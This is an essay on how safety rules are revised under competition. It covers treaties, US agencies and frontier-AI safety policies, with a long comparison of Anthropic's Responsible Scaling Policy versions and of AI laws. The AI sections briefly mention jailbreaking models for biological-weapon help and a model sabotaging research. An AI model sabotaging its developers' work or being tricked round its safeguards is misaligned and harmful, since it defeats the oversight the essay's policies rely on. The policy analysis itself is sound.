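The ozone treaty's panels and four-yearly reviews led to quick decisions in 1990 and deadlock in 2025, so a good revision procedure is evidently not enough. A sceptic could argue that no procedure can work, because if rules are easy enough to revise to keep up with the hazard, competitors can weaken protections that cost them money. Making revision hard enough to prevent this would, on this view, also make it too slow, leaving outdated or needlessly strict rules in force.

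The argument's two premises, "any procedure that keeps up can be misused" and "any procedure that can't be misused fails to keep up", are logically equivalent. A single procedure that kept up and couldn't be misused would therefore refute the argument.

The claim also assumes that whatever lets good revisions through lets bad ones through as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a board receives ten revisions that the evidence supports and ten that it doesn't. By simple majority, the board passes eight of the good ones and six of the bad. If it needs two-thirds, it passes three of the good ones and one of the bad. Changing the required majority reduces one kind of error but increases the other, as moving the limit on headlamp brightness does. A design that escaped this tradeoff, as the adaptive headlamp does, would pass, say, eight of the good revisions and one of the bad.

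### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

An expiry date ends a rule unless somebody renews it. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, recommend expiry dates for AI laws because renewal would then require evidence. They also favour mandatory reviews and "sunrise" clauses, which delay a law until, for example, an agency can enforce it. But they doubt that legislators will adopt any of these, since revisiting a decision can look like backtracking.

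In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that people would be unsure of their rights as the expiry date approached, and that there might be no government at all if they failed to agree on a new one.

Something like this happened to an American programme for protecting chemical plants from terrorists. Its legal authority was due to expire in July 2023. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked the Senate's fast-track procedure and the authority lapsed. Federal inspectors could no longer enforce security standards at some 3,200 sites. Nobody had shown that the danger had fallen, so this was erosion. Opponents would have needed a majority in both chambers to repeal the programme, but because it had an expiry date, they only had to delay its renewal.

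Renewal can also become a formality. The Patriot Act, which widened American surveillance powers in 2001, had 16 provisions that were due to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and added some safeguards.

Scheduled reviews are gentler, because the rule stays in force if nobody acts, but that also makes them easy to skip. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) collected 32 initiatives to revise existing US federal rules. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that agencies had kept any of them. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told agencies to re-examine their old rules. Only Bush's 1992 effort left a public account of its results, and one of his advisers found it hard to name specific changes that resulted.

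A uniform schedule also suits few rules well. In the model of revision costs with c = 50, the best interval is about 10.6 years for a hazard that changes at v = 0.25 and 1.7 years for one that changes at v = 4. Revising both rules every five years raises the cost to about 1.5 times the minimum for the slower hazard and more than three times the minimum for the faster one.

An executive order of April 2025 directed several agencies to attach expiry dates to their energy regulations. The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) lets the department extend a rule any number of times, but never to a date more than five years ahead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took a narrower approach. It concluded in *The Sunset Rule* (2025) that the order did not cover the vast majority of its regulations, mostly because they were part of its licensing system or necessary for its legal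 duty to protect the public. It put expiry dates mainly on rules that were duplicates or that nobody used. They include two hearing procedures that date from 2004 and have never been used, according to *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates*, a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. These rules expire on January 8, 2027, unless the NRC extends them.

One rule on the list that did matter for safety requires designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if a large aircraft hit the plant. The NRC argued that newer rules cover the same danger and that the cost was no longer justified. After critical public comments, it withdrew its plan to end the rule, then finalised that plan separately in April 2026. The requirement now ends on April 8, 2027, unless the NRC extends it by up to five years, as Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft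 impact assessment rule* (2026) reports.

The NRC was probably right to exempt its main safety rules from expiry dates, because if a reactor containment rule could expire, the public would be left unprotected whenever officials missed the deadline. But the exemption also meant that expiry dates did little to update the rules that matter most.

### Reviews that come with new evidence

McCray and colleagues reserve the term **planned adaptation** for programmes that commit in advance to reconsider a rule from scratch and to gather new evidence for that review. Only five of their 32 initiatives qualified. Some of the others changed rules without learning anything about their effects, while some studied the effects but didn't change the rules. The highway safety agency, for example, studied its past rules, but its staff knew of no one who had used the studies to revise them. The researchers found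 cases by asking lawyers and officials for examples, so five in 32 is not an estimate of how common planned adaptation is and, if anything, is probably too high.

The five programmes covered air quality, aviation safety, the monitoring of medicines after approval, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The air quality programme is the most developed. Since 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to review its limits for six common pollutants every five years. Its scientists summarise the research, and an outside committee checks the summary before other officials decide whether a limit should change.

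The reviews usually ran late, and some began only after a court ordered them. But they led the EPA to tighten some limits, relax others, and change what it measured. Its early standard for particles covered all airborne dust and soot. When studies linked illness more closely to small particles, the EPA set a limit for those under 10 micrometres across, and later one for those under 2.5. Congress had paid for some of the research to inform the next review.

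The later history partly supports the sceptic. In 2018 the EPA disbanded its panel of particle specialists, and in 2020 it kept the annual limit for the smallest particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre, although its own staff had questioned whether that protected health. Under a new president, it lowered the limit to 9 in 2024. In November 2025, after another change of president, it asked a court to annul the lower limit. So politicians could still decide which evidence counted, but the review procedure forced each administration to state its reasons, and even in 2020 the EPA did not loosen the limit.

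None of the five programmes was the regulator's own idea. Officials worry that a rule is harder to enforce if they may soon soften it, that changing their minds looks weak, and that they lack the resources to re-examine old rules. McCray and colleagues also speculate that firms would prefer a poor rule to a changing one, while campaigners fear that firms would outspend them at every review. If the campaigners are right, frequent reviews favour groups with enough money to take part in all of them.

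The law professor Jonathan Wiener has promoted adaptive regulation for years, and he helped organise the conference described in IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018). In *Environmental Regulation Going Retro*, Wiener and Ribeiro want agencies to use hindsight about old rules to improve their forecasts for new ones. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), which draws on Wiener's earlier work, goes further and recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies. It also points out that firms may react to a regulation by circumventing it or organising a backlash. It sensibly recommends preparing to live with some of the risk as well as trying to prevent it, though this concedes part of the sceptic's case.

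Regulators can keep competitors from influencing each revision by deciding in advance how a rule will change as conditions change. Bennear and Wiener (2019) call this automatic adaptation. In 2022, for example, the commission that manages Atlantic tuna adopted a formula for bluefin that uses survey results to set the total catch limit and restricts how much the limit can change at once. Governments spent years arguing about the formula, but they no longer have to negotiate the total each time. This works when everyone accepts a measure of the hazard. A formula can't respond to a danger that its writers did not anticipate, so it would not have helped with the 737 MAX, whose design introduced a new kind of danger.

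### Deadlines for regulators

A deadline deals with slowness directly. Since 1992 the FDA has collected fees from drug companies and in return promised to finish most reviews within a fixed time. Reviews became much faster, and many approvals now come shortly before the deadline.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before their review deadlines with drugs approved at other times. The odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the first group, but this estimate was very imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). The odds of later receiving the most serious kind of warning were 4.4 times as high.

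FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that they found no statistically significant difference using the agency's own records. Carpenter's group corrected its data and still found a pattern. In a longer paper in 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. Difficult drugs may take longer to review, which would produce some of the same pattern even without haste. But drugs approved after their deadlines were presumably difficult too, so difficulty can't easily explain why those approved just before the deadline did worse.

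Some officials probably cut their last questions short. An official who runs out of time can still refuse a drug, but the company and patients will complain immediately, while a rare side effect of an approved drug may take years to appear. For these officials, the deadline partly reverses the usual pattern of blame. It speeds up decisions without improving the evidence, so it doesn't resolve the dilemma. A deadline without a penalty may not even make decisions faster, as when the NRC missed the November 2026 deadline for most of its major rules.

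### Treaty changes that take effect unless governments object

Under most treaties, a government that does nothing about an amendment has not accepted it. This rule kept the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, from updating its 1960 convention on safety at sea. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force, according to IMO's *Conventions*.

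The IMO's newer treaties use tacit acceptance. Under the 1974 safety convention, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

Suppose a treaty has 90 parties, of which 50 accept an amendment, 10 object and 30 do not reply. If two-thirds have to accept, the amendment needs 60 acceptances and fails. Under tacit acceptance, it passes because 10 objections are far too few to block it. The procedure removes inertia as an obstacle without weakening real opposition, so it favours revisions that few parties oppose. It partly avoids the dilemma, and it has worked for routine safety rules for half a century.

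Tacit acceptance has not worked for greenhouse gases so far. In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, which would set a standard for ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed it. The committee planned to adopt the framework that October, after which tacit acceptance would have brought it into force in 2027. But the United States campaigned against it, threatening supporters with port levies, visa restrictions and tariffs. The United States also proposed requiring governments to accept the framework explicitly, as Bloomberg (2025) reported.

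BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by an association of shipowners, explains why this mattered. The framework set fixed dates that began soon after the 16 months needed for tacit acceptance. If governments had to opt in one by one, some requirements might have become due before the framework was law, and it might never have become law. The committee nearly voted on the question, but Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*. Adoption takes two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71 of 106, so the 49 governments that wanted to continue could not have adopted the framework alone.

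In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework (National Law Review, *IMO Net-Zero Framework*, 2026). When the committee met again in London in December, most countries backed the core design, but the committee did not vote on the framework (World Resources Institute, *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*, 2026). *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that governments will negotiate a new text in April 2027. The rules would enter into force in 2029, and ships would have to comply from 2030. If the new text replaces the old one, adoption would follow in October (Arab News, *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*).

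The new outline is also weaker. The framework had two sets of targets, and ships would have paid according to how many they missed. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline starts with a single set, and governments still have to agree on its levels. The outline would let companies that miss their targets invest in cleaner shipping and keep the returns, instead of paying into a common fund.

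Whether this delay counts as stagnation depends on whether the framework was worth its cost, which governments dispute. The delay does show that a fast route from adoption to law can't help a measure that isn't adopted. The fast route may even have strengthened the opposition, because governments that disliked the framework had little chance of stopping it after adoption. BIMCO adds that the framework was an unusual amendment because it would have raised vast sums through a treaty that normally contains technical rules. Some governments thought the treaty should not be used this way at all.

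### Separate investigators and parallel regulators

All five programmes that McCray and colleagues describe keep the people who assess the evidence apart from those who change the rules. The clearest example is the NTSB, which investigated the Potomac collision. It was part of the Department of Transportation until 1975, when Congress made it independent after cargo doors failed on DC-10 airliners and critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the NTSB's advice. FAA staff can take part in its investigations but not in its deliberations about the cause of an accident.

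This separation addresses the sceptic's worry about misuse. A manufacturer gains little by capturing an investigator who can't relax a rule, and the investigator has no approval of its own to defend. The NTSB has made more than 10,000 recommendations, and recipients have carried out over 80 percent of them. That figure counts a new warning label as much as a redesigned aircraft, so it probably overstates how well the system adapts. A separate investigator makes stagnation easier to see but can't end it, because the regulator can reject its advice, as the FAA did in November 2024 with the NTSB's advice on traffic receivers.

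Several regulators with overlapping powers can check one another more directly. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom called such arrangements **polycentric**, meaning they have many centres of decision. She studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems and found that local users often wrote and enforced their own rules successfully, within limits set by larger bodies. Users in different places could try different rules and copy what worked. Most of her cases, however, were communities whose members would suffer if the resource ran out, whereas competing manufacturers can often leave others to suffer the harm they cause.

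Whether parallel regulators err towards caution or laxity depends on how many must agree. Suppose that each of three regulators wrongly approves 10 percent of harmful products and wrongly refuses 20 percent of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Approval needed from | Harmful products approved | Safe products refused |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator acting alone | 10% | 20% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.8% |
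| All three | 0.1% | 48.8% |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 10.4% |

When a developer can choose its regulator, only the most lenient regulator's decision matters. Shipowners have long had this option, because they can register a ship in almost any country. European governments responded in 1982 by agreeing to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain unsafe ones, which gave a veto to authorities the shipowner had not chosen. In the last row, the system makes fewer errors of both kinds than any regulator alone, so a procedure can avoid trading one kind of error for the other if it adds independent judgement.

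Real regulators are seldom so independent. Foreign authorities relied largely on the FAA's work when they approved the 737 MAX, so they missed the same defect the FAA had. After the second crash they judged for themselves, and China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, followed by the European Union on March 12 and the United States on March 13.

### Entrenching the aim and leaving the means open

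The IMO's experience suggests that easy amendment procedures work best when governments already agree on the aim. A regime could therefore make its aim hard to change and its technical rules easy to change, and require the same standard of evidence to tighten the rules as to relax them. Competitors could then use the easy procedure only to propose other ways of achieving the same protection.

American air quality law already works roughly like this. The Clean Air Act requires limits that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. The EPA can revise the limits, but only Congress can change that aim.

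The Delaney Clause of 1958 entrenched the means of protection rather than the goal. It forbids the FDA to approve any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, the clause came to cover negligible risks. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from its scope and required "a reasonable certainty of no harm" for them. The rest of the clause still applies. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of the dye Red No. 3 because it causes cancer in male rats, although the agency noted that the mechanism does not occur in humans.

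An entrenched aim can still erode. In the new shipping talks, governments kept the goal of net-zero emissions by about 2050 but discussed smaller cuts in the early years and steeper ones afterwards. That may be sensible if fuels will become cheaper, but it would also let today's governments take credit for the aim while their successors bear most of the cost. The aim therefore needs interim targets, and somebody who can insist on evidence before governments change them.

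Requiring "equal evidence" for tightening and relaxing a rule means using the same cut-off whichever rule is already in force. As with drug approval, the right cut-off depends on the losses on both sides. Suppose a loose rule does 900 units of harm if the hazard is serious and a strict rule wastes 100 if it is mild. The strict rule is then better whenever the hazard has more than a 10 percent chance of being serious. The same cut-off requires different levels of confidence for the two changes, since relaxing the rule takes 90 percent confidence that the hazard is mild, while tightening it takes only a 10 percent chance that it is serious.

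Requiring 95 percent certainty before any change favours whichever rule came first, though it sounds just as fair. At any probability between 5 and 95 percent, the existing rule would stay in place, whether it was strict or loose. The cost of switching justifies only a much narrower band. If switching costs 20 units, the regulator should tighten above 12 percent, relax below 8 percent and leave the rule alone in between.

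American courts apply a version of this principle. In 1981 NHTSA, the highway safety agency, withdrew a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court decided in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that an agency has to justify repealing a rule by the same standard as adopting one. NHTSA had not explained why it didn't require airbags alone, so it had to reconsider. NHTSA later estimated that front airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives in the United States by 2017.

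The same regime also relaxed its requirements when the evidence changed. Early airbags inflated so forcefully that they killed some passengers, many of them children. In March 1997 NHTSA changed its crash test so that carmakers could fit less powerful airbags. The airbag rules survived an unjustified repeal and later adapted to new evidence, which the sceptic says no regime can do. But equal evidence did more to protect the rule than to speed its introduction, since nearly thirty years passed between the first federal proposal for airbags in 1969 and the requirement to fit them in every new car.

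### What constitutions suggest about durability

National constitutions offer a larger sample of texts meant to last and to change. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, studies those written since 1789 and estimates their typical life expectancy at 19 years, the same as Jefferson's figure. Wars, coups and other crises ended many, but design also mattered. Constitutions tended to last longer if many groups had taken part in making them, and if they were detailed and reasonably easy to amend.

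The finding about amendment supports letting a regime revise its means. People who can't amend a constitution may replace it, and an American president similarly tried to replace much of the NRC's rulebook at once. But the finding about detail counts against a regime that entrenches a short statement of purpose and leaves everything else vague. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton suggest that groups who bargain over details have more reason to defend the result and can more easily tell when somebody breaks it. For a safety regime, this favours detailed rules that officials can revise over broad principles they can reinterpret.

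However, a constitution can last because governments ignore it, so endurance does not prove adaptability. Countries with stable politics may also find it easier both to amend their constitutions and to keep them. In a 2015 paper, Ginsburg and Melton found that formal amendment rules explain little of how often countries amend their constitutions, and that a country's habit of amending, measured by its past record, is a better predictor. If safety regimes are similar, copying the ozone treaty's voting rules won't produce the same results among governments that are not used to revising their agreements.

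### Who may revise the revision procedure

Opponents who can't win under the existing procedure may try to change it. The United States tried this when it proposed explicit acceptance at the IMO, and the EPA in effect tried it too when it disbanded its particle panel. A protected aim is therefore vulnerable if its opponents can change the procedure that protects it.

The US Senate shows how weak a supermajority requirement can be. Its rules require a two-thirds vote to end debate on a change to those rules. In November 2013, a simple majority avoided this requirement by voting to reinterpret the existing rule so that 51 senators could end debate on most nominations.

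South Africa's 1996 constitution deals with the problem explicitly. Parliament can amend most of it with a two-thirds majority in the National Assembly, but amending the founding values requires the support of 75 percent of the Assembly and six of the nine provinces. This higher requirement also covers the clause that sets it, so a two-thirds majority can't lower the requirement first and then change the values. Parliament has amended other parts of the constitution more than a dozen times.

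Protecting the procedure this strongly is also risky, because the procedure may turn out to be bad. The IMO's members were right to abandon explicit acceptance in the 1970s, but they could do so only by writing new treaties. Ostrom saw an advantage in making deeper rules harder to change, since people can then rely on them while they argue about everyday ones. But no rule can guarantee that people will obey the deepest rules, and a government willing to ignore them can ignore their amendment clause too.

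Delaying changes to a regime's revision procedure would block some opportunistic changes without making the procedure permanent. Under the 27th Amendment, a law that changes the pay of members of Congress can't take effect until after the next election, so members can't be sure of benefiting from their own vote. A safety regime could likewise let a majority change its revision procedure, but apply the change only to later proposals. At the IMO in October 2025, every government knew which proposal a switch to explicit acceptance would hurt.

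## Rules for frontier AI under competition

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, write most of the safety rules they follow and can rewrite them at any time. Governments have begun to pass laws, but these mostly require the companies to publish their rules and follow them. Rules this easy to change are unlikely to stagnate because of procedure, and competition will probably determine which way they change.

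### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), an idea borrowed from American biosafety standards. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) explains that an ASL-2 model might describe how to make a biological weapon, but no more reliably than a web search. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make one.

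The table draws on the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Less detailed safeguards, and up to six months between full tests instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more commitment to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
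| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer statement that Anthropic may always choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power over outside review for the company's trust |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | New threshold for automated AI research, and fewer employees receive unredacted reports |

Five of the nine versions took effect within a five-month period in 2026. Anthropic's board approves each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but nobody outside the company can block it.

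### The promise to pause

Before 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with that promise, which did not depend on what rivals did.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) withdrew it. The new text separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit the company to following the recommendations if its rivals do not. Some commitments to delay remain for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research.

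| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
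| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No delay |

The last row, which describes the situation where competitive pressure is strongest, follows from the other rows but is not in the policy. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement at the time. Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop development but did not promise to continue it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* therefore overstated the change when it reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a rival had already released a comparable one.

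The second row has a weakness that would matter if other companies copied it. Suppose three companies each promise to match their rivals' safeguards once all the rivals have strong ones. If none has strong safeguards, all three can keep their promises by doing nothing.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the capability thresholds were ambiguous. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies were finished. Second, governments acted slowly, and American politics turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company may be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation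 RAND judged that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies.

The first-mover argument underlies all three. If a careful developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic conceded, however, that this situation had not yet arisen. It had also introduced the ASL-3 safeguards on its own at a reasonable cost. Its experience up to then did not show that going first was ruinous, so the case for version 3.0 rests on a forecast about later, more expensive safeguards.

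The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomes Anthropic's honesty but argues that it broke promises people had relied on. He thinks this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, thinks that specific commitments were a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. In a follow-up post, Mowshowitz calls the new policy a plan of action, because Anthropic can change any of it and decides for itself whether an argument for safety is strong.

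GovAI is more favourable on balance. It thinks a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain commitments it won't meet. It values the new public reports, though these still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their rules.

The two judgements are compatible. If Anthropic would have broken the promise under pressure, withdrawing it removed little protection, but people who relied on it had been less safe than they believed.

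### Which changes were erosion

Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause without claiming that the hazard had shrunk, which counts as erosion by the test applied to the headlamp rule. The best defence is that the aim was always to reduce the total risk from AI, and that a pause by one company alone could increase it. But this would justify only an exception for cases in which Anthropic could show that pausing would do harm, and the company gave up the general promise before any such case had come up.

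Anthropic's move from lists of required safeguards to a demand for a strong argument is mostly adaptation, because it wrote the early lists before it knew what the models or the best defences would look like. The drawback is that its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the argument is good enough. If the argument depends heavily on the risks that other companies create anyway, the board and the trust must also approve it.

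Two earlier changes are less clear. According to Anthropic's history of the policy, in 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days late and then doubled the maximum interval between tests to six months, explaining that haste had made the tests worse. Better tests could justify the change, although a longer interval is risky when models improve quickly. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security has to stop. It argued that misusers of biological knowledge were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it, and that few employees could steal one. That may be right, but it was not new evidence of a smaller hazard, so this change is closer to erosion.

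Version 3.0 also added protections. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. Outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company may see an almost complete version and publish their criticisms. Anthropic also sets itself public goals, which are not binding, but anyone can see whether the company meets them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed one of them, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early.

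Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The requirement therefore depends on the definition of "highly capable", which Anthropic has changed. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Under version 3.4, it must be able to replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress must double for reasons that plausibly include automation.

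The new definition excludes one important case. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual rate because the easy ideas had run out, but AI tools doubled it back to normal. The tools are contributing as much as they would if they had doubled the usual rate, yet the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace is not the runaway acceleration the threshold is meant to detect. This makes sense as a definition of runaway acceleration, but it is a doubtful condition for outside review, because a company that depends so heavily on its models for research would be harmed more if one of them sabotaged the work.

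In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The Financial Times reported the same month that Anthropic had activated part of its safety framework, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

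The other changes of 2026 were smaller. Since version 3.2, the trust can demand an outside review of any Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, which strengthens the policy. Version 3.4 lets Anthropic send the unredacted reports to as few as 200 employees instead of all regular staff. That reduces the risk of leaks, but fewer people can notice if the public version hides something important.

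### What other companies promise about their rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

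The February 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends some safeguards for the whole industry because they would do little for society if only one company used them. It adds that Google DeepMind's adoption of the framework's procedures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

The clauses differ in what happens when nobody knows how careful the rivals are, which will often be the case. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it confirms that a rival has changed the situation. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence about its rivals, so it can continue when it is uncertain. OpenAI's default is better because, like the ozone treaty's, it keeps the stricter rule in place when agreement or information is lacking. But OpenAI judges for itself whether the conditions are met, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

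### Restraint despite competition

A leading AI company can delay a model for safety reasons despite competition. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Anthropic postponed the release, even though rivals were hurrying to put out their own models and it was completing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and the company released it slightly late, as Infobae reports, citing Bloomberg.

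On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times, the company moved staff to security and monitoring during that time and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a new one to improve its successors.

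These delays show that a leading company can tolerate losing a few weeks, but not that it could tolerate losing much more. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is somewhat too low.

Anthropic made a bigger sacrifice in the summer of 2022, when it finished the first version of Claude and decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

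A firm can also benefit from restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes what he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the firms they turned down, and he says those firms then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), cautions that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them. In the two-firm example, a recruiting advantage would raise the payoff of a firm that moves alone, as customers who value safety do.

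Some researchers suspect that Anthropic's warnings are partly a business strategy. Scientific American mentions that Anthropic declined to release a model called Mythos because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, and that it called for a pause within days of filing to sell shares to the public. If the sceptics are right, competition rewarded restraint in these cases, and it is unclear whether the company would still show restraint when it no longer helped the business.

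### How three laws provide for change

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. As training methods improve, this fixed threshold will miss models as capable as those it once covered. If the computing needed for a given capability halves every year, a developer could match a 2024 model that took just over 10²⁵ operations with a 2026 model that takes about a quarter as many, which would fall below the threshold.

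The legislators expected this and let the European Commission change the threshold by itself. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. This procedure resembles tacit acceptance at the International Maritime Organization, and it can make the rule stricter or looser. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The Act therefore has good ways to revise its technical details, but the Commission still has to use them.

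Changing the Act's main duties takes new legislation, and the first big change was a delay. Companies that sell high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, were supposed to meet a list of requirements from August 2026. The technical standards that explain how to comply were not ready, so the EU postponed the start to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The Commission had proposed tying the date to the completion of the standards, a version of the "sunrise" clause that Dickinson and Frazier recommend, but the legislators preferred fixed dates. The postponement is a borderline case of erosion because, like the exception for the last two versions of the 737 MAX, it withheld a protection that people did not yet have. The separate duties for general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025.

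California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the companies. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a frontier model has to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If it changes the framework significantly, it has to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore let a company withdraw a promise to pause, as long as it disclosed the change and explained why.

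From January 2027, California's technology department will also recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. Most laws lack this kind of scheduled review based on new evidence. But only the legislature can act on the recommendations, and it can ignore them without consequence.

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would go further. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, large developers would need a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether its framework is good enough. Without that assessment, which SB 53 leaves out, a company could pass every audit by fully following a weak framework.

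The bill has several features that could help it adapt:

- It does not prescribe a testing method. Assessors could improve theirs, and the Department of Commerce could revoke the licence of one whose work proved unreliable, as the non-profit Fathom (2026) explains in a statement supporting the bill.
- Every year the Government Accountability Office would check whether there are enough assessors, whether new ones can enter the market and whether they are independent.
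- The government could impose emergency restrictions when a catastrophe is imminent, subject to review.

The yearly check is unusual because it looks for a cause of stagnation before it has done any harm. Suppose three assessors each need nine months for a review, so together they can finish four a year. If companies request eight a year, the backlog grows by four annually, and after two years a new applicant would wait two years for its review to begin. Six assessors would prevent the backlog. An early warning would be valuable, but the Government Accountability Office can only report a shortage, not license more assessors.

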